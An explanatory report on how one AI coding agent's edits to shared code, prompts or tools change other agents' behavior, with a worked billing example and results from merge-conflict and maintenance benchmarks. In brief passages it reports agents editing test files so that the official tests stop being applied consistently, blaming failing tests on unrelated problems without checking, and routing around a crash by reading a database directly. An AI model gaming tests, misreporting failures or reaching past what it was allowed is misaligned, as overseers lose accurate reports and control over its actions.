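# How One AI Agent's Edit to Shared Code, Prompts or Tools Changes Other Agents' Behavior

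## How can one agent's edit change what another agent does?

AI agents that write software, keep accounts or answer customers often share code, written instructions and tools. An agent that edits one of these, usually for a good reason of its own, can change how the other agents behave. The others may stop with an error, or they may carry on without one and produce different results. The software developer Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that the problem is older than AI, since programmers have long changed code that colleagues were building on. Hall thinks agents shorten the timeline because they can start overlapping work within seconds and finish it before a person has looked at either change.

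### Agents and what they share

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents. A surrounding program sends the model a task. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is complete. Each step depends on what the earlier tools returned, so if someone changes one of those tools, the same model may take a different path on the same task.

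Robbes and colleagues also looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted such agents by February 2026. The estimate counts any project that uses agents, so it does not show how many have several agents relying on one another's code.

A shared component is anything that more than one agent relies on, such as a piece of code, a tool, a system prompt (instructions sent with every request to a model) or a skill (a reusable package of instructions for one kind of task). Many projects also keep a guidance file, a text file of conventions and commands that the surrounding program adds to the model's input. Agents can update these files, so one agent may rewrite the instructions that the next one receives. The editing agent is the one that changes a shared component. A dependent agent is one whose behavior relies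 on that component, directly or indirectly.

### Interfaces, tests and merges

A component's interface is the set of names, inputs, outputs and descriptions declared to its users. One kind of component is a function, a named piece of code that accepts inputs and returns a result. Its interface might be a month as input and a list of orders as output. How the function builds that list is its implementation, which users can in principle ignore.

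A test runs the code on known inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It checks only what its writer thought to check. When a change breaks something that worked before, programmers call the failure a regression.

Version control software, of which Git is the best known, stores successive versions of a project's files in a repository. A saved change is a commit, and the line-by-line difference between two versions is a diff. Agents working side by side usually each edit their own copy of the repository and then merge their edits into the common version, sometimes through a pull request, a proposal that others can review first. Git compares text, so if two sets of edits touch different lines, it normally combines them without stopping. This is called a clean merge. Hall warns that a clean merge "only proves Git could combine the files". Two edits that work separately can fail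 together, which is called interference, but a single edit is enough to cause trouble.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which he set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Each agent copied the repository, worked on one task, merged in the others' changes and sent back its own. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke functions that already worked. Carlini added continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on new commits, and stricter rules against commits that broke existing code. Even so, he lists frequent breakage among the limits he could not fully remove. This is direct evidence of regressions in code that many agents share, but he gives no counts and does not separate cases where an agent broke another agent's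 work from those where it broke its own.

### An invented example: list_orders

Suppose that a furniture shop takes a $50 deposit with every order and sends an invoice for the rest at the end of the month. A billing agent writes the invoices. A refund agent works out which deposits the shop must return, and a forecasting agent decides how much cash to keep in reserve for refunds. The billing and refund agents both use a shared function:

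```python
def list_orders(month: str) -> list[Order]:
    return [o for o in orders if o.month == month]
```

The list includes cancelled orders. The billing agent invoices everything on it, so customers who have cancelled still receive bills. To correct this, the billing agent adds a condition to the second line:

```python
def list_orders(month: str) -> list[Order]:
    return [o for o in orders
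            if o.month == month and o.status != "cancelled"]
```

The invoices are now right, and the billing agent's tests pass. The function's name, input and output type are unchanged.

The refund agent, however, had been finding cancelled orders by checking the status of each order that list_orders returned. The list no longer includes cancelled orders, so the agent reports that no refunds are due. The report looks normal because in some months nobody cancels. The forecasting agent reads it and lowers the refund reserve. The forecasting agent has never called list_orders, and only a dependency graph (a map of which components and agents rely on which others) would connect it to the edit.

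Suppose customers cancel 20 orders in June, and withdrawing a mistaken invoice costs the shop $15 in staff time. The edit then saves $300. The shop owes those customers $1,000 in deposits with or without the edit, so the loss comes from refunding them late. If each late refund costs $25 in complaints and card disputes, the shop loses $500. Meanwhile, the forecasting agent has cut the reserve from $1,000 to nothing and the shop has spent the cash, so it pays another $100 to borrow when the refunds finally fall due.

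| Agent | Before the edit | After the edit | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Invoices 20 cancelled orders | Invoices none of them | +$300 |
| Refund | Finds 20 deposits to return | Reports no refunds due | −$500 |
| Forecasting | Holds $1,000 in reserve | Holds nothing | −$100 |
| All three | | | −$300 |

### Locally beneficial edits

An edit is locally beneficial when the editing agent's own results improve. Write *g* for that gain and *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ for the effects on each of the *n* dependents, where a loss is negative. The total effect is

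*N* = *g* + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ.

The edit is locally beneficial if *g* > 0 and harmful overall if *N* < 0. Both conditions hold for the change to list_orders, where *N* = 300 − 500 − 100 = −300.

The billing agent's task and tests measure only *g*. The other terms are effects on other agents, mostly later, and the billing agent cannot estimate them without finding out who uses the function and for what. These effects can also be gains. The same edit would help a warehouse agent that had been packing cancelled orders, and if that saved the shop $400, the total would be +$100. But twenty customers would still be waiting for their deposits, so an edit with a positive total can still do harm.

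The correction did damage because the billing agent made it inside list_orders, which the other two agents also used. The billing agent could have left that function alone and dropped the cancelled orders in its own code after calling it. That would have saved the same $300 without harming the other two agents.

### Hyrum's law

The refund agent relied on how list_orders actually behaved. The function's interface did not specify whether the list would include cancelled orders.

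Software engineers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It concerns APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. The 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google* states that once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," whatever the API's contract promises.

Wright gave an extreme case in an interview, SE Radio's *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024). While reorganizing some basic file-handling code, his team changed a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what a program does. The change shifted the line numbers in the file, and a test elsewhere in the company began to fail because somebody had pasted an error message into it word for word, including the line number.

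The book's example is the order in which a program gets items back from a hash-based set, a common way of storing a collection. Most programmers know that this order is not guaranteed, yet people write code that depends on it. Some programming languages now shuffle the order to prevent this, but some code uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers and would break if the order became fixed.

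Wright calls the law an observation from years of maintaining Google's code, a very large body of software written by people. It doesn't specify how often such reliance arises or how many users are "enough". There is still good reason to expect the same of agents, because an agent in a loop runs a function, looks at the output and adjusts its work to fit, which is how reliance on unpromised behavior arises. In the case of list_orders, two users were enough.

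The book advises engineers to include the work of finding and repairing breakages when judging whether a change is worth making, which amounts to estimating the *d* terms before obtaining *g*.

Because an edit can change behavior without changing the interface, counts of breaking changes can miss some of them. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports potential breaking changes, which disrupt existing uses of a component, in 3.45% of the file-level changes that agents made to Python projects and 7.40% of those that people made. For refactoring, which reorganizes code without meaning to alter what it does, agents had the higher rate, at 6.72% against 4.36%. The study's detector checks for 17 structural patterns, such as a missing function or a changed parameter. It would miss the edit to list_orders, which contains none of them, and it can flag a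 function that nobody uses. The lower overall rate for agents is therefore encouraging only about interfaces, and the figures can't show whether agents make more or fewer silent changes than people do.

### Crashes, silent changes and changed choices

If the billing agent had renamed the function to list_active_orders, the refund agent's next call would have failed with an error. That would have been disruptive, but the error would have helped locate the cause. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a coding agent that built on its own earlier changes, which had passed their tests. On a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed because the code used names that were no longer defined anywhere. The same agent solved the task when it started from the human developers' version. The agent in this study inherited its own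 work, but a second agent starting from the same code would have encountered the same undefined names.

An agent can continue its task after a crash. It receives the error message as a tool result and may try another method, perhaps reading the order database directly, and so finish the task in a way nobody planned.

A silent change in output gives no such signal. At the network company Cloudflare, one edit, made by people rather than agents, caused both a crash and a silent change. Prince (2025) recounts in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that engineers changed the permissions on a database to improve security and reliability. An existing, unchanged query then began to return duplicate rows, because its developers had assumed that it would see only one database. The duplicates went into a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software loads, and pushed the file past a limit of 200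 entries. The newer version of the company's traffic-routing software failed and returned error pages. The older version kept running without errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers' rules for blocking bots still worked as written, but because the score was wrong, they would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

Agents have done the same to each other on a smaller scale. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports a case with two sub-agents, helpers that a main agent starts for parts of a job. Both kept their test data in a temporary folder with the same name. After one had filled the folder, the other replaced it, and the first carried on with the wrong data.

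A change in an agent's choices is even harder to trace, because an agent can make a bad choice while working properly. It is sensible for the forecasting agent to lower the reserve when the report shows no refunds due, so someone who inspected that agent would find no fault in its code, instructions or reasoning.

Few real traces show one agent's edit changing what another agent does. One possible example comes from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a set of experiments in which models spent days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. In one run, the model noted in its reasoning that the code had "changed unexpectedly" and that a subagent might have edited the shared directory. It later started new subagents with instructions to only analyze and not edit any files. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and cites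 the episode as a reason for rules on who may modify what. The model may have given those instructions because of another agent's edit, but the published trace does not confirm that a subagent made the edit or that the model's suspicion led to the instructions.

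## Why do changes that work alone fail when they are combined?

The billing agent's change to list_orders caused damage on its own, but edits that work separately can also fail when combined. This can happen when two agents edit the same program at the same time. Each agent tests its edit on a copy that lacks the other's, so neither has run the merged program.

### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

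To merge two branches, Git finds their latest common ancestor, called the base, and works out which lines each branch has changed since. If only one branch changed a passage, Git takes the new text. If both changed the same or neighboring lines in different ways, there is a textual conflict, and Git stops and leaves the choice to somebody else. Git also stops when one branch deletes a file that the other has edited, or when both add different files under the same name.

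Git misses some conflicts. In an example from *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (Santos de Jesus, Bonifácio and Borba, 2023), a developer changes a function's inputs while a colleague, some lines away, adds a call in the old form. Git combines the edits without a warning, but the merged program doesn't compile, which is called a build conflict. According to *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025), two earlier studies found that most build conflicts occurred because one branch had removed or changed a declaration, such as a function's definition, that the other still referred to. Python doesn't check such references before a program starts, so the same mistake causes an error only when the program reaches the faulty line.

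In a semantic conflict, the merged program builds and runs but does something that one of the developers did not intend. Santos de Jesus and colleagues describe a function that deletes vague words such as "possibly" from a text. One developer adds a step that also deletes doubled words. Another makes the function act only if the text contains a vague word. Each version works on its own. After the merge, "the the dog" keeps its doubled word, because it contains no vague word and the function skips both steps.

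Git misses build and semantic conflicts because it compares only text. Horwitz, Prins and Reps noted in *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (1989) that a purely textual merge doesn't guarantee how the merged program will behave.

### A price cache and a bulk update

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, present STALE, a benchmark for failures of this kind among coding agents. They begin with an invented service that keeps prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores prices after the first lookup so that later requests are faster. It also changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy whenever a price changes. Agent B starts from the same base and adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Adapted to the furniture shop, the merged code looks like this:

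```python
prices = {"chair": 100}            # stands for the database
cache = {}

def get_price(item):               # edited by agent A
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = prices[item]
    return cache[item]

def update_price(item, amount):    # edited by agent A
    prices[item] = amount
    cache.pop(item, None)          # delete the cached copy

def bulk_update(changes):          # added by agent B
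    prices.update(changes)
```

Git merges the two edits cleanly. Suppose the shop then cuts the price of a chair from $100 to $80 with a bulk update:

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_price("chair") | 100 | 100 | Returns 100 |
| bulk_update({"chair": 80}) | 80 | 100 | |
| get_price("chair") | 80 | 100 | Returns 100 instead of 80 |

No error appears, and the shop keeps charging $100. Agent A's cache was correct as long as every price change went through update_price, which was true in agent A's copy of the code. The merged program works correctly only if all code that changes a price also deletes the cached price. Agent B had no way of knowing this, because its copy had no cache.

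### The formal definition of interference

Horwitz and colleagues gave this kind of failure a precise definition. Start the base program, the two edited versions A and B, and the merged version M in the same state, and compare the final value of some variable *x*. A correct merge meets two conditions:

- If A or B ends with a different value of *x* from the base, M ends with that new value.
- If the base, A and B all end with the same value of *x*, so does M.

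When the base, A and B all end with different values of *x*, no merge can meet the first condition, because *x* cannot hold both A's value and B's value. Horwitz and colleagues say that A and B interfere in this case.

A merge can also go wrong even when a correct merge is possible. In an example from *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018), two branches each add 1 to *x*. If *x* starts at 0, each branch alone ends with 1, but the merged program performs both additions and ends with 2. *RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of interference that covers this case. Under it, two edits also interfere if the merge loses one branch's change to a value or alters a value that neither branch altered. The merge in the price cache example loses a change, since a query after a bulk update returns 80 in agent B's version but 100 in the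 merged version.

Interference in this formal sense is not always a fault, because the people who made the changes may want the combined effect. Santos de Jesus and colleagues therefore use the term "semantic conflict" only for interference that somebody does not want.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether an edit changes its behavior. Tools instead make a cautious estimate by tracing which variables, files and stored data each edit reads and writes. Santos de Jesus and colleagues search for four cases: one edit writes a value that the other reads, both edits write values that an unchanged line then uses, one edit overwrites the other's result, or one edit controls whether the other's code runs, as the condition about vague words did.

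In the shop's code, bulk_update writes the prices that get_price reads, so such a trace would connect the two edits. It would still connect them if bulk_update also cleared the cache and nothing were wrong. Such false alarms are a known weakness of the method. Lira and colleagues give an example in which one developer moves a tax calculation into its own function without altering it, while another changes the discount that feeds into it. Their tool discards a warning if one developer's part in it was only this kind of reorganization. On 99 merge cases from Java projects, this removed nearly 32% of the false alarms.

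### How STALE counts interference

STALE uses tests to detect interference. Let *F*ₐ be the set of tests that fail with agent A's patch alone (a patch is a set of edits), *F*ᵦ the set that fail with agent B's patch alone, and *F*ₘ the set that fail on the merged code. The measure is

Δ = the number of tests in *F*ₘ that are in neither *F*ₐ nor *F*ᵦ.

If three tests fail on the merged code and one of them already failed with agent B's patch alone, Δ = 2. The two new failures may have the same cause, so Δ is not a count of defects. Xia and colleagues merge the same patches they tested separately. If they generated new patches for the merge, a difference between two attempts by the same model could look like interference.

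The researchers' own first results were wrong because they ran each patch on only its own task's tests but ran the merged code on both tasks' tests. If agent B's patch broke one of agent A's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like interference, even though agent A's patch played no part in it. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could stop the official tests from being applied consistently. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the full set of tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference in real pull requests disappeared.

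The corrected formula can miss failures that involve a new feature, because a test of that feature fails on any version that lacks it. Agent A's version has no bulk_update, so a test that calls it fails there, and the formula would exclude the wrong chair price from the count. In their experiments on real helper functions, Xia and colleagues describe a looser criterion, under which the agent's code passes alone, merges cleanly and fails once the other change is present. If they applied the corrected formula to the historical pull requests, it would have missed cases where one agent's patch broke the other's new feature.

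### What STALE found

The simplest experiment in STALE used Django, a Python framework for building websites. Xia and colleagues added four small helper functions to a copy of Django and asked an agent to write code that called them. A script stood in for a second agent and changed the interfaces of up to four helpers by renaming them, adding a required input or changing the type of result they returned. The first agent could not see these changes.

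When one agent renamed helper functions or added inputs to them, and another agent worked without seeing the change, the number of failures after the merge equaled the number of changed helpers in every trial. An agent that saw the finished change before starting had no failures. When the change was to the helpers' result types, even an agent that had seen it averaged 0.13 failures per run. Failures matched changes exactly in the unseen case because the task allowed little freedom, since code that calls three missing functions will fail in three places. The match does not predict how failures would grow in a larger project.

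The second experiment used real tasks from 685 merged Django pull requests. The researchers formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common, then kept the 417 whose original patches merged cleanly and whose tests worked from a shared starting version. A GPT-5-class model wrote new patches for both tasks in each pair, working on each without seeing the other. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, in a single test. A newer model, GPT-5.5, showed none in 72 runs on the most closely linked pairs.

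The third experiment returned to scripted changes but applied them to 12 existing Django helpers. One of these, phone2numeric, converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The script renamed it phone_to_numeric, while GPT-5.5 wrote a new function that removed spaces and hyphens from a number and then called the helper by its old name. The new function passed its tests alone and merged cleanly, then raised an error because the old name no longer existed. Across the 12 helpers and three types of change, interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

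Xia and colleagues also tested whether a warning would prevent these failures. They generated a short message from the script, so it described a finished change completely and accurately. With the four added helpers, a message of about 130 tokens (roughly 100 words) cut the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04. With the existing Django helpers, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. All 36 runs with a changed result type succeeded, but when the script had added a required input, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself and caused a textual conflict. Results varied by helper, from 9 successes in 9 runs for phone2numeric to 3 in 9 for urlencode. STALE did not test messages that agents write while they are still working, which may be less complete.

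The scripted changes in STALE all alter interfaces, and in a compiled language the compiler would catch most of them as build conflicts. None resembles the price cache, where every name and input stays valid but the program returns a wrong answer. The benchmark's high failure rates therefore come from the kind of conflict that is easier to detect.

### Why 97% is not an everyday rate

The 97% from the experiment on existing Django helpers estimates how often a pair of simultaneous edits fails after merging when one edit breaks an interface that the other has just begun to use. Every pair in that experiment had this conflict, because the script always broke the interface and the task always required the agent to call it. The everyday rate of this kind of failure also depends on how often such pairs occur. If they made up 1 in 20 simultaneous pairs, about 5% of all simultaneous pairs would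 fail this way, and if they made up 1 in 1,000, about 0.1% would. STALE does not estimate their frequency.

The rate of one case in 834 runs is closer to what ordinary work would produce, but it may be too low because developers and reviewers had already made the original changes fit together. In one historical pair, the first pull request added inputs to a function and the second added a call to it. They worked together because the first left the old form of the call valid. The selection also required the original patches to merge cleanly and left out pull requests that the project never accepted. Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *BulkPR-Bench*. Project histories record the combinations that maintainers tried, but not what would have happened with the others. Partly for this reason, they wrote 581 new pull requests for their benchmark.

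Still, the agents in the 834 runs wrote their patches from scratch without seeing each other's work. Their success suggests that such patches seldom break existing behavior when combined, as long as the tasks are compatible.

Agents working separately do much worse when their tasks require different changes to the same code. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests for the same program. In one group of tasks, both requests required changes to the same code. For example, one agent might have to make a sort ignore capitalization while the other made it run in descending order. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 62% of these tasks when it received them together. Two agents that did not know of each other did so in 16%, although each usually passed its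 own tests. In a second group, the two pieces of code had to be compatible. For example, one could not expect a list from a function that returned a dictionary in the other. The single agent succeeded in 86% of these tasks and the pair in 57%.

Agents wrote both patches in these experiments, so the results are more direct evidence of how agents affect one another than STALE's scripted changes are. The experiments do not measure how often combined changes fail in everyday work either, because the researchers kept only tasks in which the two requests interacted. They also do not isolate failures that follow a clean merge, because agents that edit the same code can cause textual conflicts too.

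### Conflicts among agents' pull requests

Researchers have measured textual conflicts in real projects on a much larger scale. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging agents' pull requests into their target branches, using pull requests that were still open or had closed without being merged. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) instead merged pairs of agents' pull requests that had been open in the same project at the same time. A follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), tested pairs of accepted pull requests that changed at least one of the same source files.

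| Study | What the researchers merged | Merges tested | Textual conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogenrwot and Businge | One unmerged pull request and its target branch | 107,026 | 27.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests from the same coding product | 601 | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two open pull requests from different products | 115 | 41.7% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Two accepted pull requests with a source file in common | 5,936 | 21.1% |

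The AgenticFlict rate doesn't necessarily apply to all agents' work. The 142,652 pull requests that met its criteria were about 15% of the original collection, and a conflict is one reason a pull request may remain unmerged. On the other hand, the method misses conflicts that somebody resolved before a successful merge. An agent's pull request may also conflict with a person's edit, since the target branch contains everybody's work. Conflict rates ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for OpenAI Codex, which supplied more than two-thirds of the sample. They also rose with size, from about 10% for pull requests that changed around 2 lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25. Ogenrwot and Businge had no comparison group of people's pull requests.

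The same three researchers later withdrew their interpretation of the gap between 19.8% and 41.7% as a sign that different products work together especially badly. When they compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects, 17 same-product pairs and 26 mixed pairs had conflicts, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (*p* = 0.078). Subramanian and colleagues also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts from the earlier sample, the two pull requests had changed none of the same files. These conflicts came from the branches' histories. One branch might have started from a newer version of the project and so contain other people's edits to a file that the second branch had changed. The researchers could reconstruct 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly.

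Agents often work in parallel. Xu and colleagues found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests were open at the same time as another one in the same project. Their data end in July 2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

None of these studies ran the merged programs, so they did not measure build or semantic conflicts. The price cache would count as a successful merge in all of them. Textual conflicts are far easier to study because Git can check for them without installing or running the project. In the logs that Subramanian and colleagues collected, half of the merges took 0.02 seconds or less.

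### How often clean merges fail

The best available count of failures after a clean merge predates coding agents. In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), Brun, Holmes and colleagues repeated 1,694 merges that human developers had made in Git, Perl 5 and the storage system Voldemort. Git reported textual conflicts in 266 of them. Of the 1,428 clean merges, 24 failed to build and another 109 failed their tests, so about 9% were faulty. The paper's text gives this figure as 33%, but its table shows that 33% is the share of all conflicts that Git did not report.

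The rate ranged from about 5% of clean merges in Git to 34% in Perl 5. Brun and colleagues assumed that developers had saved only versions that passed their tests. If some saved versions failed, part of the 9% would be failures that existed before the merge. STALE's corrected procedure excludes such failures.

Recent industry evidence comes from companies that sell merge queues, which test each pull request together with those ahead of it before merging. Atlassian's *Merge queues* describes the company's own pull requests passing their tests, merging cleanly and then breaking the main branch in combination, but gives no count. In *State of Merge Queues 2026*, Danjou (2026) analyzed more than 200,000 merges by customers of his company, Mergify, and reports that 1 in 20 merges in private projects would have broken the main branch. Within the same projects, the rate was 1.9% for AI-assisted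 pull requests and 4.4% for the rest, which is evidence against agents' changes being especially likely to fail at this stage. But these figures do not separate pull requests that fail only in combination with other changes from those that are faulty on their own.

To measure how often agents interfere with each other, researchers would need records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it. Xia and colleagues propose keeping the shared starting version, each agent's separate patch and the steps in between. Researchers could then run the same tests on each patch alone and on the combined patches to estimate *p*, which Xia and colleagues had to set in advance in their own experiments.

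## What do later agents inherit from earlier agents' edits?

When agents work one after another, the later agent can read the earlier one's edit before it starts, which prevented nearly all failures in STALE's simplest experiment. But the later agent also inherits any mistakes in that edit, usually without warning. Counting failures over a series of tasks doesn't show how much harm this does, because the later tasks may be harder anyway.

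### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* gives an agent the same task twice, with different starting code. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three successive tasks based on changes that developers made, such as bug fixes and new features. For the second and third tasks, the agent starts once from code containing the developers' earlier changes and once from code containing its own. The instructions, model and tests are the same both times.

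The agent never sees the tests. Before using an episode, the researchers applied the developers' changes in order and confirmed that each task's tests still passed after the later changes, apart from a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails when an agent works on its own code, the agent's edits caused the failure.

The study covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models. These ten combinations gave 2,000 possible pairs of runs on later tasks, of which 1,996 were available. Each system built only on its own edits, so the results are evidence about how an agent's edits affect its own later work.

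In paired runs of the same task, starting from the agent's own earlier code instead of the developers' code lowered the success rate by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The rate was lower in all ten combinations. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the runs in the agent's own-code condition did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

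A stricter measure also requires the tests from all earlier tasks to pass. On this measure the gap was 14.0 points, and nearly all of it came from cases in which the inherited code was already failing earlier tests:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
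| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The first row covers about two-thirds of the inherited repositories and, weighted by the number of pairs, accounts for 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new tasks. Part of the 14.0-point gap follows from how the stricter measure is defined, because an agent that inherits a failing test must repair it to succeed, even though nobody asked it to. The loss on new tasks is better evidence that inherited failures interfere with other work.

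Many of these failures were not regressions. When the agents worked on their own code, they solved about 43% of first tasks on average, so more than half of the second tasks began with the first one still unsolved. In 28% of all cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task.

When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the study found no measurable disadvantage. After the researchers excluded tasks that earlier edits had already solved and a few that they could not check, agents scored 2.7 points higher on the stricter measure when they started from their own code than from the developers' code (−0.5 to +6.1). For the new task alone, the estimate was −1.1 points (−3.8 to +1.6), so a modest loss is possible. Success rates from the developers' code show that these tasks were also easier, so the result is weaker evidence about code that agents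 write for harder tasks.

### How a defect spreads to the next task

One episode in SWE-Maintain comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs. Its main class, PatchSet, could read a diff from an open file. The first task was to add a function, from_string, that accepts the diff as a piece of text. The developer wrapped the text in StringIO, a standard Python tool that makes text behave like a file. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split the text into lines instead:

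```python
# Developer's version
return cls(StringIO(data))

# Agent's version
return cls(diff.splitlines())
```

StringIO keeps the newline character at the end of each line and splitlines removes it, although the two look equivalent. For the text "a\nb\n", where \n stands for a newline, StringIO yields "a\n" and then "b\n", while splitlines yields "a" and "b". The library needs the newlines, so the agent's version failed the hidden tests.

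The second task was to let PatchSet itself accept text. Starting from the developer's code, the agent used StringIO and succeeded. Starting from its own code, it found the earlier function and copied its method:

```python
if isinstance(f, string_types):
    f = f.splitlines()
```

The new task then failed for the same reason as the first, and the library now had two faulty functions. Each task ran in a fresh session, so the agent didn't remember writing the first function. It had only the code to go by, and nothing in the code marked the method as wrong.

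But memory may not help much. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend a software feature over 2 to 10 stages, and each agent kept its conversation from one stage to the next. The models were newer and included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. After a failed stage, the agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

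The agents implemented a stage's new behavior correctly 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded and 22.6% of the time when it had failed. Some of this gap exists because stronger agents are more likely to pass both stages. But Wang and colleagues also examined the failed later stages and found that defects from earlier stages had caused 72.9% of them, wholly or in part.

The agents' own tests gave them little protection. In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran failed, and in 321 of these the agent blamed the failure on an older or unrelated problem. It checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

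Agents can also break things that used to work, and studies differ on how often this happens. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that regressions built up faster than agents could repair them. In FeatureArc, which used newer models, only 3.3% of the runs that ended with a working feature had broken older behavior. That figure excludes runs in which the feature failed, where damage may be more common.

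### CodeThread and code that passes its tests

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents' code is harder to build on than human code, even when it passes its tests. Their method, CodeThread, starts with a project as it stood before developers resolved a known issue. The researchers empty some of its functions, and an agent rewrites them from a description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and does not already resolve the issue. The same model then tries to resolve the issue, once starting from the agent's version and once from the human original.

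The study drew on 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and used four models that are now fairly old: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Success rates were lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. They were higher in three, but the largest gain, 6.2 points, was a difference of one task out of 16. Across the 406 tasks the researchers could compare for all four models, the average drop was about 5.5 points.

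In 454 cases, the model succeeded from only one of the two versions, and in 64% of these it was the human version. To find out why, Patel and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds that the model succeeded only from the human version change with each property of the code. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

Standard maintainability metrics, such as a function's length, nesting depth and number of branches, did not explain the gap. For the rewritten functions, the metrics' odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03. These estimates are imprecise (the interval for branches runs from 0.53 to 1.61), so a moderate effect is still possible.

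A better predictor was whether the agent had changed which inputs a function rejects or how it handles errors. Such a change made the odds that only the human version would succeed 1.83 times as high. In one C program, the human version of a function returned zero to signal to the calling code that an operation had failed. The agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. The follow-on edit kept this behavior, and its test failed. Metrics based on length or branching would barely detect such a change, because a function can respond differently to an error and still be about as long and complex as before.

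Even so, these changes explain only a minority of the failures. A language model reviewed 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's version differed in more than style. It attributed the failure to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and classified the failure as unrelated in 195 (74.4%). The study did not establish what caused the unrelated failures.

### Failing tests or harder code?

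The two studies appear to explain the drop in performance differently. SWE-Maintain attributes it mainly to inherited code that fails earlier tests. CodeThread excludes such code from the start and still finds a drop. Its 5.5-point drop should therefore be compared with the 1.4 points that agents lost in SWE-Maintain when the inherited code passed all earlier tests.

Project size may explain some of the difference. Half of SWE-Maintain's projects have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the typical change by a developer is 17 lines long. CodeThread's largest losses came from SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks often involve long edits to several files. SWE-Maintain also used newer models. Neither study ran the other's design on its own projects, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

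The explanations are also more similar than they seem, because an agent can get behavior wrong that no test covers. The change in error handling in the C program was a mistake that no test had yet exposed. In SWE-Maintain, the edits that caused the undefined names described earlier had also passed the tests of two tasks before a third exposed the problem. In both studies, the clearest cause of later failures is that the earlier agent got some behavior wrong, whether or not a test caught it at the time.

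There is less evidence that agents write code that works correctly but is hard to extend. SWE-Maintain measured six properties of earlier edits, including their size and complexity, and none predicted that the next task would fail. Neither SWE-Maintain nor CodeThread rules out this problem, because SWE-Maintain had only 36 such failures to analyze and most of CodeThread's failures have no known cause.

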